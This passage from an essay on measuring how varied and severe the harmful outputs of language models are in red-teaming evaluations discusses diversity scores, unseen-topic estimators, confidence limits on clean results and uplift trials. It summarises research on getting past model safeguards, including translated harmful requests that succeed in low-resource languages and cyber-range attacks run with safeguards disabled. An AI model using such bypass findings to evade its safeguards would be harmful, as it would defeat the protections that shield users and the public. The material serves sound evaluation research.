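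An evaluator can score each cell by its highest severity, since one serious output may be enough to delay a release, however mild the others are. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) counts a category as covered only if its highest severity exceeds a threshold. Munshi and colleagues used a threshold in a similar way to count harmful cells. With a threshold of 0.5 on the list of ten topics, X gets 0% coverage and Y gets 20%. Each category can have its own threshold, so an evaluator could set a lower one for biological weapons than for spam. Like a count of filled cells, a maximum is sensitive to single errors. If a judge wrongly gives a high rating to 1% of mild texts, a cell with 100 mild texts has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm, so an expert should read the highest-rated text in each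 cell.

A category in which every text has a severity of 0.5 has the same mean severity as one in which half the texts are harmless and half have a severity of 1. Reporting the full severity distribution distinguishes these cases. It also shows developers whether a new version of a model produces fewer severe texts or just more harmless ones. However, each category needs enough outputs for its distribution to be reliable.

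**Quality-weighted Vendi score.** Nguyen and Dieng (2024), in *Quality-Weighted Vendi Scores and Their Application to Diverse Experimental Design*, multiply the Vendi score of a set by the average quality of its items:

qVS = (Σ sᵢ ÷ n) × VS

Here sᵢ is the quality of item i, n is the number of items and VS is the Vendi score. An evaluator of harmful outputs would use severity as the quality. If different topics count as completely dissimilar, X scores 0.2 × 10 = 2.0 and Y scores 0.9 × 2 = 1.8.

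The scores are again nearly tied. Changing the order of the Vendi score doesn't help, because a set with equal shares of completely dissimilar items has the same score at every order. A biased judge can easily break the tie. If it rated X's texts 0.18 too high and Y's correctly, X would score 3.8. Adding harmless outputs can also lower the score of a set that contains severe ones. If Y produced eight copies of an unrelated harmless text as well as its two severe texts, its score would fall from 1.8 to 0.34.

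These flaws are serious when the score is used to judge a model, but Nguyen and Dieng designed it to choose which molecules or materials to test when each test is expensive. In their experiments, selecting candidates with the score produced 70% to 170% more effective discoveries than other methods. Expert review is also expensive, so the score could help an evaluator pick a small batch of outputs that are both severe and unlike one another.

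### Counting only outputs that meet a quality bar

A model with a low diversity score can produce more distinct outputs of good quality than a model with a high one. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, call what matters here effective semantic diversity. In its simplest form, it is:

effective semantic diversity = number of distinct valid outputs ÷ total number of outputs

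Suppose one model writes 32 programs. Four work, and each does something different, so the model scores 4/32, or 0.125. Another model also writes 32 programs. Of these, 24 work, but they do only 12 different things. This model scores 12/32, or 0.375, although its working programs are more repetitive.

Shypula and colleagues tested models from the Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families on 108 open-ended programming tasks, with 32 programs per task. A program was valid if it ran without errors and returned a result for every test input. Two programs were equivalent if they returned the same results. The researchers could therefore judge quality and distinctness by running the programs, without a language-model judge. They also used 100 creative writing prompts, for which a language model rated quality and similarity.

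One comparison was between models trained only on example answers and models also trained on people's preferences. The table shows the effect of preference training in standard deviations. Positive numbers mean an increase, and researchers usually call an effect above 0.8 large.

| Measure | Programs | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| Validity or quality | +0.97 | +2.36 |
| Variety of wording | −0.83 | +1.48 |
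| Diversity of content, ignoring quality | −1.86 | −2.39 |
| Effective semantic diversity | +0.77 | +1.54 |

Preference-trained models varied their wording less in programs but more in creative writing. In both, they scored lower on diversity measures that ignored quality and higher on those that included it. Their valid programs were more repetitive, but they produced so many more of them that they still scored higher when quality was included.

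A weakness of the result for programs is that the main comparisons used a pairwise version of the score which, as printed, counts a valid program and a broken one as different. A set of 16 copies of one valid program and 16 broken programs would then score 0.52, although it contains only one distinct valid program. The formula for creative writing doesn't have this problem, and the creative writing result was in the same direction.

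An evaluator of harmful outputs could count the distinct outputs above a severity threshold, in place of the distinct valid ones. If harmful texts follow the same pattern as programs and stories, ranking models by raw diversity could put the models in the wrong order. The count would be less reliable than for programs, though, because nobody can safely test whether a harmful text works.

### Outputs that are harmful in appearance but wrong

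Varied harmful text may be of little use if it is inaccurate. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured how much accuracy models lose when someone gets past their safeguards. Judging the accuracy of real harmful answers is difficult, so the researchers used mathematics and biology questions with known answers and made models treat them as forbidden. They then compared the models' accuracy with and without the restriction and the attempt to get past it:

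jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy after getting past safeguards) ÷ normal accuracy

The calculation leaves out refusals, so it measures only the quality of the answers a model gives. A model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 60% has a tax of 25%.

Across eight techniques, the tax ranged from almost nothing to 92%. In one case, a model's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 94% to about 8%, a 91% relative drop. Techniques with similar success rates often had very different taxes, so an attack success rate is a poor measure of how good the resulting answers are.

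Unworkable texts can raise a diversity score, so an evaluator who compares two output sets should check a sample for accuracy before treating the more varied set as more worrying.

The tax may be much smaller for recent models. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found an average loss of 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 7.7% for the more capable Claude Opus 4.6 at its maximum thinking effort. Nikolić and colleagues had found that the tax did not shrink with capability across three sizes of Llama 3.1. The newer result is a good reason not to assume that a strong model's harmful outputs are inaccurate.

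Accuracy also matters more for some harms than for others. A wrong step could make weapon instructions useless, but a scam message doesn't need to be true, and hate speech can do harm without containing any usable information.

### When variety matters at low severity

Severity describes a single text, but some harms add up over many texts. Suppose a messaging service blocks any message after its first 100 copies. A scammer who sends one text to 10,000 people reaches only 100 of them. If he instead writes 100 different texts and sends each to 100 people, he reaches all 10,000, even if none of the texts is more severe than the original.

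When a filter looks for copied messages, differences in wording matter even if every message describes the same scam. A word-overlap score may then be the right measure of how well a set of messages would get past the filter, though it is a poor guide to kinds of harm. If the filter compares meanings instead, rewording the scam would help less, and an embedding score would be more informative. The evaluator should choose a measure of similarity that resembles the filter's.

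Variety also helps someone who doesn't know in advance what will work. Nguyen and Dieng give the example of a scientist who wants several different candidate materials because a promising one may turn out to be impossible to make. The same could be true of scams. If each of ten different scams has an independent 5% chance of fooling a particular person, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 40%. For ten copies of one scam, the chance would be closer to 5%, because someone who sees through the first copy will probably see through the rest.

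Model X could therefore be a bigger problem than model Y for a messaging service, because ten mild scams sent to thousands of people may cause more total loss than two severe ones that a filter soon blocks. This argument is much weaker for biological weapons, where a single workable text could matter more than any number of mild ones.

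## Estimating what the sample has missed

An evaluator collects 200 fraud texts from a model, labels each by topic and finds 40 topics. Twelve topics appear once, six appear twice, and the other 22 account for the remaining 176 texts. To estimate how many topics a larger sample would add, she can use ecologists' methods for estimating how many species they failed to catch. The estimates apply only to further outputs collected in the same way, which may reach only part of the risk space.

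### The accumulation curve

An accumulation curve plots the number of different topics found against the number of outputs collected. It rises steeply at first, when almost every output adds a topic, and flattens as repeats become common. Its shape depends on the order of the outputs, so the evaluator should average it over many random orders.

The slope at the end of the curve is the probability that one more output adds a topic. To estimate it, she can imagine shuffling the 200 outputs. The last output in the shuffled order adds a topic only if no other output shares its topic. Twelve of the 200 outputs meet that condition, so the probability is 12/200, or 6%. *On species richness and rarefaction* derives the same estimate from the expected slope of the curve.

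A curve can look flat while many topics remain unseen. If 1,000 unseen topics each had a probability of 1 in 100,000, they would together make up 1% of outputs, and the curve would rise by only about one topic per 100 outputs.

### Good-Turing and Chao1

The share of outputs whose topic appears only once is the Good-Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953. Chao1, named after the statistician Anne Chao, estimates the total number of topics. If n is the number of outputs, S the number of topics found, f₁ the number seen once and f₂ the number seen twice, the formulas are:

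probability that the next output is a new topic ≈ f₁ ÷ n = 12 ÷ 200 = 6%

total number of topics ≈ S + f₁² ÷ (2f₂) = 40 + 144 ÷ 12 = 52

Schmitz and Rahmann (2025) derive the second formula in *A comprehensive review and evaluation of species richness estimation*. Suppose every rare topic is equally likely and appears λ times on average in 200 outputs. Under the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare events, the number of topics seen once is about λ times the number never seen, and the number seen twice is about λ/2 times the number seen once. Here 12 topics were seen once and 6 were seen twice, so λ is 1 and about 12 topics were never seen.

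The two estimates are consistent. If the twelve missing topics share the 6% probability equally, each has a 0.5% chance of appearing in any one output and would appear once on average in 200 outputs. Another 200 outputs should uncover seven or eight of them.

Rare topics are seldom equally likely, though. Very unlikely ones are usually absent from the sample, so they barely affect f₁ or f₂. Chao1 is therefore best read as a minimum, meaning that the model can produce at least about 52 topics under these conditions. *The Rest is Silence* (2025), which applies the method to music, points out that the resulting coverage is a maximum. Here, the 40 topics found are at most about 77% of the total. Ecologists also use the term "sample coverage" for one minus the Good-Turing estimate, here 94%, but that estimates the share of future outputs that will fall within topics already found, not the share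 of topics found.

The true total can be far above the minimum that Chao1 estimates. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) gives an example in which a language model answers one question 15 times. The answers have six different meanings, three of which appear once and two twice. The example assumes that the sample has missed 21 other meanings, each with a probability of 1%. The Good-Turing estimate of their combined probability is 20%, close to the true 21%. But the Chao1 estimate of how many there are is 2.25, about a ninth of the true number.

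Small samples also make the estimates unstable. With 15 answers, one more or one fewer singleton (an item seen once) changes the Good-Turing estimate by almost 7 percentage points. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a known guarantee for larger samples that, with probability 1 − γ, the error for n outputs is at most 1/n + 2.42√(ln(4/γ)/n). At 95% confidence and 200 outputs, this limit is 36 percentage points. If 12 of those outputs are singletons, the estimate is 6%, and the guarantee allows a true value anywhere from 0% to 42%. That range is a worst case, since a count of 12 singletons typically varies by three or four from batch to batch, which moves the estimate by about 2 points.

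A better estimator reduces the error only a little. In *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, Lee and Böhme (2024) used a search program to find estimators for each sample, and these had a mean squared error about 20% lower than Good-Turing's.

### How topic labels change both estimates

Both estimates, like coverage of a grid, depend on how finely the evaluator divides the topics. She might merge eight of her 12 singletons into larger topics, or split 20 texts off from the larger topics because each describes a slightly different scheme.

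| Labelling | Topics found | Seen once | Seen twice | Chance that the next is new | Chao1 total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merged | 32 | 4 | 6 | 2% | 33 |
| Original | 40 | 12 | 6 | 6% | 52 |
| Split | 60 | 32 | 6 | 16% | 145 |

Every row uses the same 200 texts. Her search looks nearly complete with the merged labels, but with the split labels it has found well under half of the topics. If she treated every text as its own topic, the estimated chance that the next text has a new topic would be 100%, and the version of Chao1 for samples with no pairs would give a total of about 20,000 topics. For this reason, *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), which uses Good-Turing to estimate how often a deployed system will meet unfamiliar conditions, treats defining a "species" as a key step. The evaluator should choose her definition before she sees the counts and also report the results under at least one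 other definition.

Labelling errors affect this estimate more than they affect most statistics because they tend to create singletons. Suppose four of the 12 singletons are really phishing messages with the wrong label, an error rate of 2% across the sample. Correcting them leaves 36 topics, eight of them seen once, and lowers the estimated number of missing topics from 12 to about five.

Biologists have this problem with DNA, where reading errors can look like rare species. Schmitz and Rahmann note that researchers often delete singletons before analysis, but this also removes information that the estimators need. *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors* instead proposes a way to estimate the true number of singletons. The evaluator has only 12 fraud texts and can check each label by hand.

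Clustering programs such as BERTopic can cause the opposite error. If they leave out topics with only one or two texts, there are no singletons, and the Good-Turing estimate of the missing probability is 0% however much is missing.

### When prompts adapt or outputs are steered

The estimators assume that every output is an independent draw from a process that does not change. An evaluator meets this assumption if she runs the same prompts with the same settings on the same model and lets no output influence the next, but red teamers rarely work this way.

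Steering a model away from repetition inflates the estimates. If someone counted the topic labels in *HarmProfile*, which no model could use twice, every topic would be a singleton and Good-Turing would put the missing probability at 100%, even for a model that was running out of new topics. A search that keeps modifying its earlier successes makes the missing probability look small, because it produces many versions of a few topics and few singletons.

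Software testers call this problem adaptive bias. *STADS* (2018) applies species estimators to fuzzing, which tests software for faults by running it on huge numbers of generated inputs. Many fuzzers learn from earlier inputs, so the chance of reaching each behaviour changes during a run. In the paper's experiments, early estimates were often much too high or too low, but the average bias shrank towards zero as the number of inputs grew. A red team with a few hundred outputs may not have enough data to benefit from this improvement. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) notes that ecologists can correct for some adaptive sampling plans and argues that testers need similar corrections.

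Retraining makes the estimates even harder to interpret. *NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) models systems that generate candidates, keep the ones that pass a check and retrain on them. It shows that such a system can focus on its early successes and never produce others that it could once have reached. Good-Turing applied to the latest batch estimates what that batch missed from the current version of the system, but not how much remains undiscovered over the whole process. An automated red-teaming system that trains on its own successes has the same problem.

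One remedy is to collect a separate batch with fixed prompts and no feedback, and compute the estimates on that batch alone. The evaluator can then test the estimates on new outputs. If the estimated missing probability after 200 outputs is 6%, about six of the next 100 should have topics that the first 200 lacked. If 20 do, either the process has changed or the labels are unreliable.

### A use on language-model outputs

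Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, applied both estimators to text that language models generated. To find the best prompt for a task, they collected short instructions that might improve a prompt, treated each different instruction as a species, and estimated how many their search had missed. The instructions were harmless, but an evaluator of harmful outputs could run the same checks.

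They first varied the definition of a species. For five tasks, they collected three batches of 60 instructions and grouped instructions that shared enough words. With a strict grouping rule, nearly every instruction counted as new, and the supply seemed unlimited. With a looser rule, the same instructions gave estimated totals of about 191 to 550, depending on the task.

They also changed the model that proposed the instructions. For one benchmark, the estimated total was 337 with a small Qwen model and 1,061 with a stronger one, so the estimate reflected how many useful instructions one model would suggest, not how many exist. Leaving out one batch at a time moved the estimate of 337 to anywhere between 159 and 498. When they resampled whole batches, the lower limit for the total fell to 23, and the lower limit for the chance of a new instruction fell to zero. Reporting only "337" would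 make the estimate seem much more precise than it is.

Spangher and colleagues also tested forecasts of how much further instructions would improve a prompt. The typical error was about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1 when they forecast up to eight instructions ahead. But later results exceeded the predicted 95% ceiling 27% of the time, instead of the expected 5%. The forecasts were accurate on average but too often underestimated the maximum, which matters most when estimating how bad the worst output could be.

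They also found that, on four of five benchmarks, instructions the search had found only once were more useful than those it had found three or more times. The missing instructions therefore could not be assumed to be minor. Harmful topics may or may not follow this pattern, but neither estimator measures severity. A missed topic with a probability of 1 in 10,000 adds only 0.01 percentage points to the missing probability, but it could be the most severe topic and would appear about 100 times in a million outputs.

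The researchers say that their estimates concern what "this sampling process" has not yet drawn. An estimate from the plateau in *HarmProfile* would also have described the sampling procedure, not the model. The model wrote about all 100 missing topics once someone named them.

### Coverage of an outside reference

Instead of estimating what is missing from the sample alone, an evaluator can compare the sample with a collection from elsewhere. Yang, Wenger and So (2026), in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, did this for creative tasks by measuring how much of the range of human responses a model reaches. Their method has four steps:

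1. Turn a reference set of human responses, and an equally large set of model outputs, into embeddings.
2. Set a radius from the typical distance between neighbouring human responses. They used the median distance to the 15th-nearest neighbour.
3. Compute LLM Coverage, the share of human responses that have at least one model output within the radius.
4. Compute the In-Boundary Rate, the share of model outputs that have at least one human response within the radius.

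In their illustration, four people suggest uses for a rope: lassoing cattle, lassoing cows and steer, making a swing, and wearing it as a belt. A model's outputs are lassoing cattle, making a swing, and using the rope as a lash. The first output matches two of the human responses and the second matches one, so three of the four are covered and coverage is 75%. Two of the three outputs match a human response, so the In-Boundary Rate is 67%.

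Even a second group of people would not match every response in the first, so the researchers computed both measures for an equally large set of human responses that they had held back. The table averages the results for five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, each at two temperatures. (Temperature is a setting that controls how random the sampling is.)

| Task | Model coverage | Human coverage | Model in-boundary | Human in-boundary |
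|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses for a rope | 35% | 89% | 94% | 90% |
| Lists of unrelated words | 39% | 89% | 98% | 93% |
| Harry Potter fan fiction | 47% | 89% | 97% | 90% |

Almost every model output resembled something a person had written, but the models missed more than half of what people wrote. Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 increased coverage of uses for a rope from 21% to 50%, so part of the gap came from the sampling settings. When outputs from several models were pooled, each added model increased coverage by less, and the pool still covered less than one human sample of fixed size. The gap between models and people was largest for unusual responses. If harmful outputs follow this pattern, a model's most typical frauds will be easy to collect, but unusual ones will be under-represented.

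The percentages depend on the radius. On the rope task, models reached 21% of the human level with a smaller radius and 60% with a larger one. Texts that were close in the embedding space also did not always have similar content. Human and language-model judges checked pairs that the method counted as matches and found 77% of the rope pairs clearly similar, but only 32% of the fan fiction pairs clearly similar in their events. Yang and colleagues acknowledge another weakness in the fan fiction comparison. The models wrote complete short stories to a prompt, while the human texts were excerpts that people had published for other fans.

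This approach has an advantage over a diversity score because the evaluator can read the responses the model missed and the outputs that match nothing in the reference.

### What could serve as a reference for harm

No one has a representative sample of all harmful uses, so an evaluator has to choose among imperfect substitutes.

Incident records are good evidence that a topic matters because they show harms that have happened, but they exclude harms that nobody has noticed, reported or attempted. Gaikwad (2026) also points out in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* that incident databases draw mostly on English-language news, so they over-represent harms in English-speaking countries. A model's outputs could match every recorded fraud and also include an unrecorded one that is common in a country whose press the database doesn't cover.

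Expert lists can include harms that have left no public record. For fraud, the experts might be bank investigators, police officers and people who support victims. Each group lists what it encounters, and the overlap between independent lists gives a rough idea of what they all miss. If one expert lists 30 kinds of fraud, another lists 20, and 12 appear on both, the estimated total is 30 × 20 ÷ 12 = 50. The two lists contain 38 kinds in total, so about 12 are missing. Lists from experts with the same training will overlap more than independent lists would, which makes this estimate too low.

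Threat models describe who might attack, why, and how. They can include harms that have never occurred, which is essential for biological weapons, where waiting for incidents would be unacceptable. They are also the most speculative of these references, and readers can't tell from a threat model alone what its authors left out.

An evaluator can use the human comparison from Yang and colleagues with any reference. For example, she could split incident records by year and measure how much of the later half the earlier half covers. A model that covers 55% of the later incidents does about as well as the historical record if the earlier incidents cover 60%, but much worse if they cover 95%.

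### What a clean result can show

Sometimes the question is whether a model produces one particular harm at all. If 200 independent outputs contain no example, the evaluator can find the highest rate that is still plausible. At a true rate p, the chance of seeing none in n outputs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately:

upper limit on the rate, at 95% confidence ≈ 3 ÷ n

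If none of 200 sampled outputs shows a particular harm, the upper 95% confidence limit on its rate is about 1.5%, which would still allow 15,000 cases in a million outputs. The limit is roughly three divided by the number of outputs. Drug safety researchers call this the rule of three and use it when a trial finds no cases of a side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that zero detected events do not show that a drug is harmless, and advises readers to ask how thorough the detection was. If a judge misses half of the harmful outputs, the limit doubles to about 3%.

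Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how far a clean result should change someone's mind. The calculation compares two hypotheses, such as a harm rate of 1% and a safer rate of half that. A clean result on n prompts multiplies the odds in favour of the safer rate by:

[(1 − safer rate) ÷ (1 − higher rate)]ⁿ

With 520 prompts, the size of the well-known benchmark AdvBench, a clean result multiplies the odds by about 14. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, it multiplies them by only 1.3. Kaur turns this into two theorems, which show that within a fixed testing budget, a clean result can shift the odds by a chosen factor if the harm rate is above a certain threshold, but not if it is below. With a budget of 100,000 independent prompts and the modest aim of doubling the odds, the threshold is a harm rate of about 1 in 72,000.

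| Prompts needed if the higher rate is | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To double the odds of the safer rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| To multiply the odds by ten | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| To keep the chance of a lucky clean result below 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |

The mathematics is elementary, as Kaur says, but the table is useful because it shows in advance which claims a test can support. Kaur compared it with eight published test suites of 250 to 2,100 items. At a harm rate of 1%, seven of the eight are large enough that a model would have less than a 5% chance of passing by luck. At 0.1%, none is, and a model would pass AdvBench by luck 59% of the time. Comparing two models takes even more prompts. Detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% with 80% reliability takes about 3,700 per model, and the eight suites would detect it between 15%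 and 59% of the time. These figures reflect only the suites' sizes and the assumed harm rates. They do not rank the suites by quality, since one measures needless refusals of safe requests and another uses multiple-choice questions.

Kaur also argues that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single observed failure. With 520 prompts, this is true when the higher of the failure rates being compared is above 0.13%. Above about 0.27%, however, both results favour the safer hypothesis. At a rate of 1%, for example, 520 prompts should produce about five failures, so seeing only one is reassuring. A clean benchmark still does not cancel out a failure that someone has reproduced, because the reproduced failure shows that the model can produce the output, and no number of clean results can rule that out.

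The prompts also have to be independent. If they come in families of m similar prompts whose results have correlation ρ, the effective sample size is roughly n ÷ [1 + (m − 1)ρ]. Eight templates with 25 variants each make 200 prompts, but with a correlation of 0.1 they give about as much information as 59 independent ones. The upper limit on the harm rate then rises from 1.5% to about 5%.

Adaptive red teaming is an extreme case. Kaur counts 100 prompts as one trial if an expert adjusts each in light of the last. One trial can still be informative. Suppose a campaign would report the harm in 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it reports no harm, the odds that the model is acceptable are multiplied by nine. If it would instead report the harm in 85% of acceptable models, with the rate for unsafe models unchanged, the factor is only 1.5. Evaluators can estimate the rate for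 unsafe models by running the procedure on a model known to have the dangerous capability. Kaur finds that laboratories often build such models but almost never report the result.

### The threat-model coverage gap

A limit such as 3/n applies only to the kinds of prompts tested. Gaikwad uses the term "threat-model coverage gap" for the difference between the population a threat model was written for and the population that uses the system. Here the threat model is the set of harms, attacks and settings that a benchmark includes. Gaikwad argues that automated red teaming can search this set more thoroughly than people can, but cannot be expected to find what the set omits.

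The argument draws on two older fields, cryptography and medicine. Academic cryptographers concentrated on the mathematics of their systems, but a 1993 survey of fraud at cash machines traced almost all of it to faulty implementation, poor management and human procedures. Pulse oximeters measure blood oxygen through the skin, and manufacturers calibrated them mostly on light-skinned people. A 2020 study found that the devices missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. In both cases, more tests of the same kind would have given more precise answers without revealing the problem.

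Gaikwad tested Llama-3.1-8B with 75 requests from HarmBench, in English and in machine translations into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. The model gave no unsafe answers in English, but gave 35 in 375 attempts (9.3%) across the other languages. By the rule of three, the English result gives a 95% upper confidence limit of about 4% on the rate of unsafe answers. That limit may be correct for English, but every other language had a measured rate above it, from 6.7% to 10.7%.

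The evidence is only suggestive. A small safety classifier labelled the answers, and no native speakers checked them. The 375 attempts are five translations of the same 75 requests, so the significance test, which treats them as independent, probably overstates the certainty. The experiment also supports just part of the argument. It shows that testing only in English can miss failures in other languages, but the harms were already on HarmBench's list and a program did the translating, so automated methods could find this gap once a person had decided to look for it. Showing that outside evaluators find harms that automated methods can't would require giving both the same starting list and comparing the new categories each adds.

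Gaikwad proposes measuring how efficiently a method searches a stated threat model separately from how quickly it finds uncatalogued harms. To measure the second, the evaluator could plot an accumulation curve against the number of reviewers added instead of the number of outputs. If the curve for fraud has flattened after 200 outputs but jumps when an investigator from another country writes the prompts, it flattened because the earlier prompts were limited.

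## From varied outputs to claims about capability

Suppose the evaluator finds that model A's fraud texts are more varied than model B's and concludes that A can help with more kinds of fraud. She is assuming that a model's outputs reflect everything it could write about. If they don't, a model with repetitive outputs may still have broad capability. She is also assuming that a model that writes about a task could help someone complete it. If that is wrong, a model may be of little practical help even though its outputs are varied.

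### Broad capability behind repetitive outputs

Language models tend to give similar answers when asked the same thing many times. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave models 100 open-ended requests, such as one for a motto about success and wealth, and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. In 79% of these sets, the average cosine similarity between answers exceeded 0.8, even with sampling settings that allowed a lot of randomness. Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models from the same company produced the same motto.

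Two answers can have a similarity of 0.8 without repeating the same idea. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) examined pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so there is still some repetition, but much of the similarity comes from answering the same request.

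Schaeffer and colleagues also collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 models. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers. The answers also contained 36 other comparisons, most of which appeared only when a model listed several metaphors instead of giving one. The models could therefore produce many comparisons that they rarely chose when giving only one.

Much of this narrowing happens during post-training, when developers turn a base model, which only continues text, into an assistant. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), Karouzos, Tan and Aletras found that two finished assistants from the open model Olmo 3 kept only 34% and 38% of the base model's embedding diversity. Across 15 tasks, with 16 answers to each prompt, the average Vendi score fell from about 3.4 to 1.8.

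The assistants lost diversity without losing a corresponding share of their ability. On a set of school mathematics problems, every version of the model solved 94% to 97% of the problems at least once in 16 attempts. The base model was right on 56% of single attempts, while one of the assistants was right on 93%. Judging capability by diversity would have favored the base model, even though it was much less reliable.

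Some of the lost diversity was a loss of incorrect answers. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 83% of the loss remained on an instruction-following test, but less than 10% on one set of programming problems.

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, give a mathematical reason for the narrowing. Developers often train a model towards answers that people prefer, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. If β is the strength of the penalty and people choose between two answers, the ideal result of this training is:

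new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × (share of people who prefer it)^(1/β)

Suppose two answers start out equally likely and 80% of people prefer the first. After training with β = 0.1, a typical value, the odds of the first answer over the second become (0.8 ÷ 0.2)¹⁰, or about a million to one. The trained model will almost never give the second answer to that request, but it may well do so when someone asks for that answer specifically, as happened with the 100 missing topics in *HarmProfile*.

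### How temperature and wording change the score

An evaluator can change a diversity score without changing the model. The simplest way is to change the temperature, t. The sampler raises the probability of each possible next word to the power 1/t, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose a single word decides which of two frauds a model writes about, and the probabilities are 99% and 1% at a temperature of 1.

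| Temperature | Share of texts about the second fraud | Chance that two texts describe different frauds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01% | 0.02% |
| 1 | 1% | 2% |
| 2 | 9% | 17% |

The model can write about both frauds at every temperature. But if the evaluator uses the last column as her diversity score, the score rises more than eightfold between temperatures 1 and 2.

Temperature affects every word, including those that don't decide the topic. Slocum and colleagues found that a temperature of 1.4 made short stories more varied but less fluent, and produced many strings that were not words. Those strings could raise a diversity score based on word overlap.

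Wording can have an even larger effect. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of their request for a metaphor, across 12 topics and 15 models. The most effective one added a sentence telling the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. This nearly tripled the effective rank, an eigenvalue score similar to the Vendi score, from 43.7 to 120.2. When a language model labelled the main idea of each answer, the effective number of ideas rose from 3.34 to 3.99, a difference that could easily be chance. This count is uncertain, because the labeller could not classify about 40% of the reworded answers.

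Asking a model for variety may not bring out everything it can write. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, had assistants brainstorm ideas before writing a story, or write several different stories in one session. Both methods generally increased variety, but the assistants' stories were still less varied than the base models'. If a model doesn't produce a topic under one prompt, or even several, that is therefore weak evidence that it can't write about it.

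### Varied outputs without practical help

Researchers can test whether a model helps people complete a task by comparing people who use the model with people who don't. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) did this in a real laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet with leading language models. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted five tasks that stand in for making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

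The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The models seemed to help most with growing cells, which 68.8% of people with models and 55.3% of people without them managed, but that difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that access to the models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

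Text is a poor substitute for outcomes. For example, people with language models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the other group, but they asked for the correct materials about as often.

The trial does not show that the models were useless. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people reached the step with language models than without them. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The models date from mid-2025 and are much weaker than current ones, so the result is a poor guide to how much help a novice could get now, though the trial's method is still a good way to find out.

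Computer-based tests can give very different results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested novices on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks, using models of the same generation. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The tasks and participants differed from those in the laboratory trial, so this figure is not directly comparable with the trial's 1.4. But the gap suggests that even correct answers on a screen can overstate how much a model helps with physical work. A diversity score is even weaker evidence, because it doesn't check whether the answers are correct.

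Zhang and colleagues also found that the models working alone often did better than novices using them. A trial with novices may therefore underestimate what a more skilled user could get from the same model.

### Checking whether a model completed the task

In cyber offence, evaluators can have a model attempt a task on a simulated system and check the result automatically. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. A model succeeded if it obtained a particular secret that gave it administrative control of the research systems. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

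The result did not depend on how varied the models' text was, or on anyone judging how harmful or convincing it was. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists other limits of the result. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no human defenders responded to the attack, and a setup error gave the models an easier start than intended. AISI also did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

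Zero Energy is strong evidence that the two models can complete one difficult task, but showing breadth requires counting successes across many tasks. In September 2026, the AI security company Irregular reported such a count in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. The model solved 20 of 22 short challenges at least once. On a harder set, it succeeded 63% of the time on easy challenges, 30% on medium ones and 39% on hard ones, and it solved none at the highest level.

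Counting every task that a model solved "at least once" makes the model look more capable if it makes many attempts. A task that it completes 5% of the time has a 40% chance of being counted after 10 attempts and a 92% chance after 50. A count of completed tasks should therefore be reported with the number of attempts and the success rate on each task.

Partial progress also needs to be reported separately from full completion, because a model that never finishes an attack can average as many steps as one that sometimes does. AISI reported in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of 32 steps on an easier simulated network and finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts.

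### What diversity can still contribute

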